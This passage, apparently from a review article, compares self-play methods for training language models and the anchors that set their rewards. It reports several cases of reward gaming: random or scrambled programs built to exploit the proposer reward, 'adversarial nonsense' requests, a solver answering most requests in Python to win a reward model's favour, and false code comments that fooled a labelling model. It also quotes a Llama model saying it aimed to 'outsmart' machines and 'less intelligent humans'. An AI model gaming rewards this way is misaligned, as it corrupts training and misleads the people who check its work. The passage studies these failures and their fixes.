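| Induction | Some inputs and outputs, and a description | Program | Runs it on pairs the solver has not seen |

Hiding some of the pairs in the induction task protects slightly against gaming, because a program that only lists the visible answers will fail.

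The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. The reward is highest for tasks that the solver only occasionally gets right. A program that printed heads or tails at random could exploit this, so the system runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. Such a program would pass this check half the time and earn about 0.5 when it did, but a rejected program scores −1, so its average reward would be about −0.25.

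The check can't exclude every question that the solver can only guess at. A program could put a number through a long scrambling calculation and return the last digit. It would pass because its output would be the same every time, but a solver that couldn't follow the calculation would guess right about one time in ten, and the proposer would earn a reward of about 0.9. This would waste training time, but the labels would still be correct. In R-Zero, a question the solver can only guess at wastes training time and also creates a false label.

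Absolute Zero raised a coding model's average score on coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model scored 48.6 after training on a fixed set of 57,000 problems, but it started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. From that same starting point, Absolute Zero reached 46.8, and another model trained on 8,500 fixed problems reached 46.3. Training on self-made problems therefore worked about as well as training on fixed ones, though the models also differed in how their developers trained them.

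Training the proposer made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for new tasks, the average score fell by 1.4 points. The benchmarks also don't measure other aspects of safety. During training, a Llama model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that such systems still need oversight.

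*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses optimisation software in a similar role. Its model averaged 81.6% on six benchmarks without expert-annotated training data, better than most methods that used such data. Optimisation software can find the best solution to a set of equations, but it can't check by itself whether the equations match the problem described in words, so the translation from words to equations may still contain errors.

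### Games and reward models

The rules of a game can also determine who earns reward. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a language model on multi-turn, zero-sum games against itself to improve its reasoning. The opponent changes as the model learns, while the rules stay fixed. Nobody has to label an answer, and two players can't both gain by agreeing on a falsehood, because one player's win is the other's loss. The method still has the usual limits of self-play. KataGo had an exact rule for winning but kept a blind spot that its copies didn't exploit. A bug in the game's code would also remain, whoever was playing.

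There are no rules or programs for checking answers to requests such as "explain this" or "plan a lesson". *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) scores such answers with a fixed reward model. A single Llama model with 3 billion parameters writes the requests and answers them. As solver it receives the reward model's score, and as proposer it receives the negative of the average score. The contest is zero-sum, but the winner depends on the learned reward model instead of on rules, as it would in a board game.

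In some experiments the contest degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". A proposer rewarded when answers score badly has no incentive to make sensible requests, much like the maze-builder that walled off the goal. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model was meant to prevent this, but didn't always. The solver also exploited one reward model by learning to answer most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help.

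Their remedy was to have the original model also score each exchange from 0 to 7, with points for a clear request and for a useful answer. This quality score is added to the reward for both roles. Suppose a nonsensical request leads to a reward-model score of 1 and a quality score of 1, while a clear but difficult request leads to scores of 3 and 6. Without the quality score, the proposer's reward is −1 for the nonsense and −3 for the clear request, so training favors nonsense. With the quality score, the rewards are 0 and 3. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

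The benchmark results suggest a smaller effect. They are each trained model's win rates against the original model on AlpacaEval. Because of ties, the original would win a third of the time against itself.

| Training | From the original model | After ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on existing requests | 40.9% | – |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
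| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

The quality score made almost no difference when training started from the original model. It helped more when self-play followed ordinary training, but performance fell on some kinds of requests, including those typical of chatbot users.

Changing the reward model may have mattered more than adding new requests. During development, Kuba and colleagues mostly used the reward model that had favoured Python, and found that higher rewards didn't lead to better AlpacaEval results for any of their methods, presumably including ordinary training on existing requests. For the results in the table, they used a different reward model, which they described as very reliable. With this reward model, training on existing requests worked about as well as training on new ones.

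*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role that evolves alongside the proposer and solver. Like other judges that learn from their own output, this one could drift, and the proposer and solver could drift with it.

### Comments that fooled a labelling model

*ACES* (2023) gives its puzzle generator a target set of skills and archived puzzles as examples. Python verifies that each new puzzle's solution works, and a labelling model classifies the puzzle by the skills it requires. False comments written by the generator led the labelling model to mislabel puzzles.

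Dharna and colleagues call the labels dishonest, but the false comments could at first have simply repeated the skills the prompt asked for. Once the labelling model accepted such a comment, the puzzle entered the archive and could serve as an example for later puzzles. Because the archive started with only three puzzles, early mistakes would have made up a large share of the examples.

In ACES, false comments in the code changed the labels that the labelling model assigned. Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by showing the model the code without its comments. The code check had never failed in this way, because Python ignores comments. In Absolute Zero, a false comment might even be useful. It could mislead the solver and earn the proposer more reward, but Python would still supply the right answer, so the solver would learn to read the code more carefully.

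### The anchor or the changing problems

| System | What anchors the reward | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A program that runs | Outputs that are fixed but impossible to predict in practice |
| SPIRAL | The rules of a game | Bugs in the game, and blind spots that both players share |
| R-Zero | A vote among the solver's answers | Invalid questions, and agreement on wrong answers |
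| Language Self-Play | A reward model | Nonsensical requests, and answers in a style the judge overrates |
| ACES | Python for solutions, a language model for skills | False descriptions of the code |

Most of the difference between these systems seems to come from the anchor. Shafayat and colleagues produced a collapse with a fixed set of problems and largely prevented it by changing only the source of the labels. In ACES, the generator exploited the language model's labels but not the check for working code, although both applied to the same puzzles.

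Changing the problems also had effects, which depended on the anchor. In R-Zero, it introduced invalid questions, which a carefully written fixed set would mostly avoid. It also made the remaining questions harder, so the vote became less reliable. R-Quest shows that a changing set of problems can stay useful for at least ten rounds, but it relied on a stronger model to teach the solver what a valid question looks like.

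The comparisons with fixed sets of problems measured benchmark scores, which can change for reasons other than gaming. Absolute Zero's tasks would suit a more direct test. An experimenter could train some models on a fixed set of programs and others on programs that a proposer keeps writing. Within each group, the experimenter could base rewards on Python for some models and on a vote for others. The experimenter could also check every answer with Python, without changing the vote-based rewards, to measure how often each group earned reward for a wrong answer.
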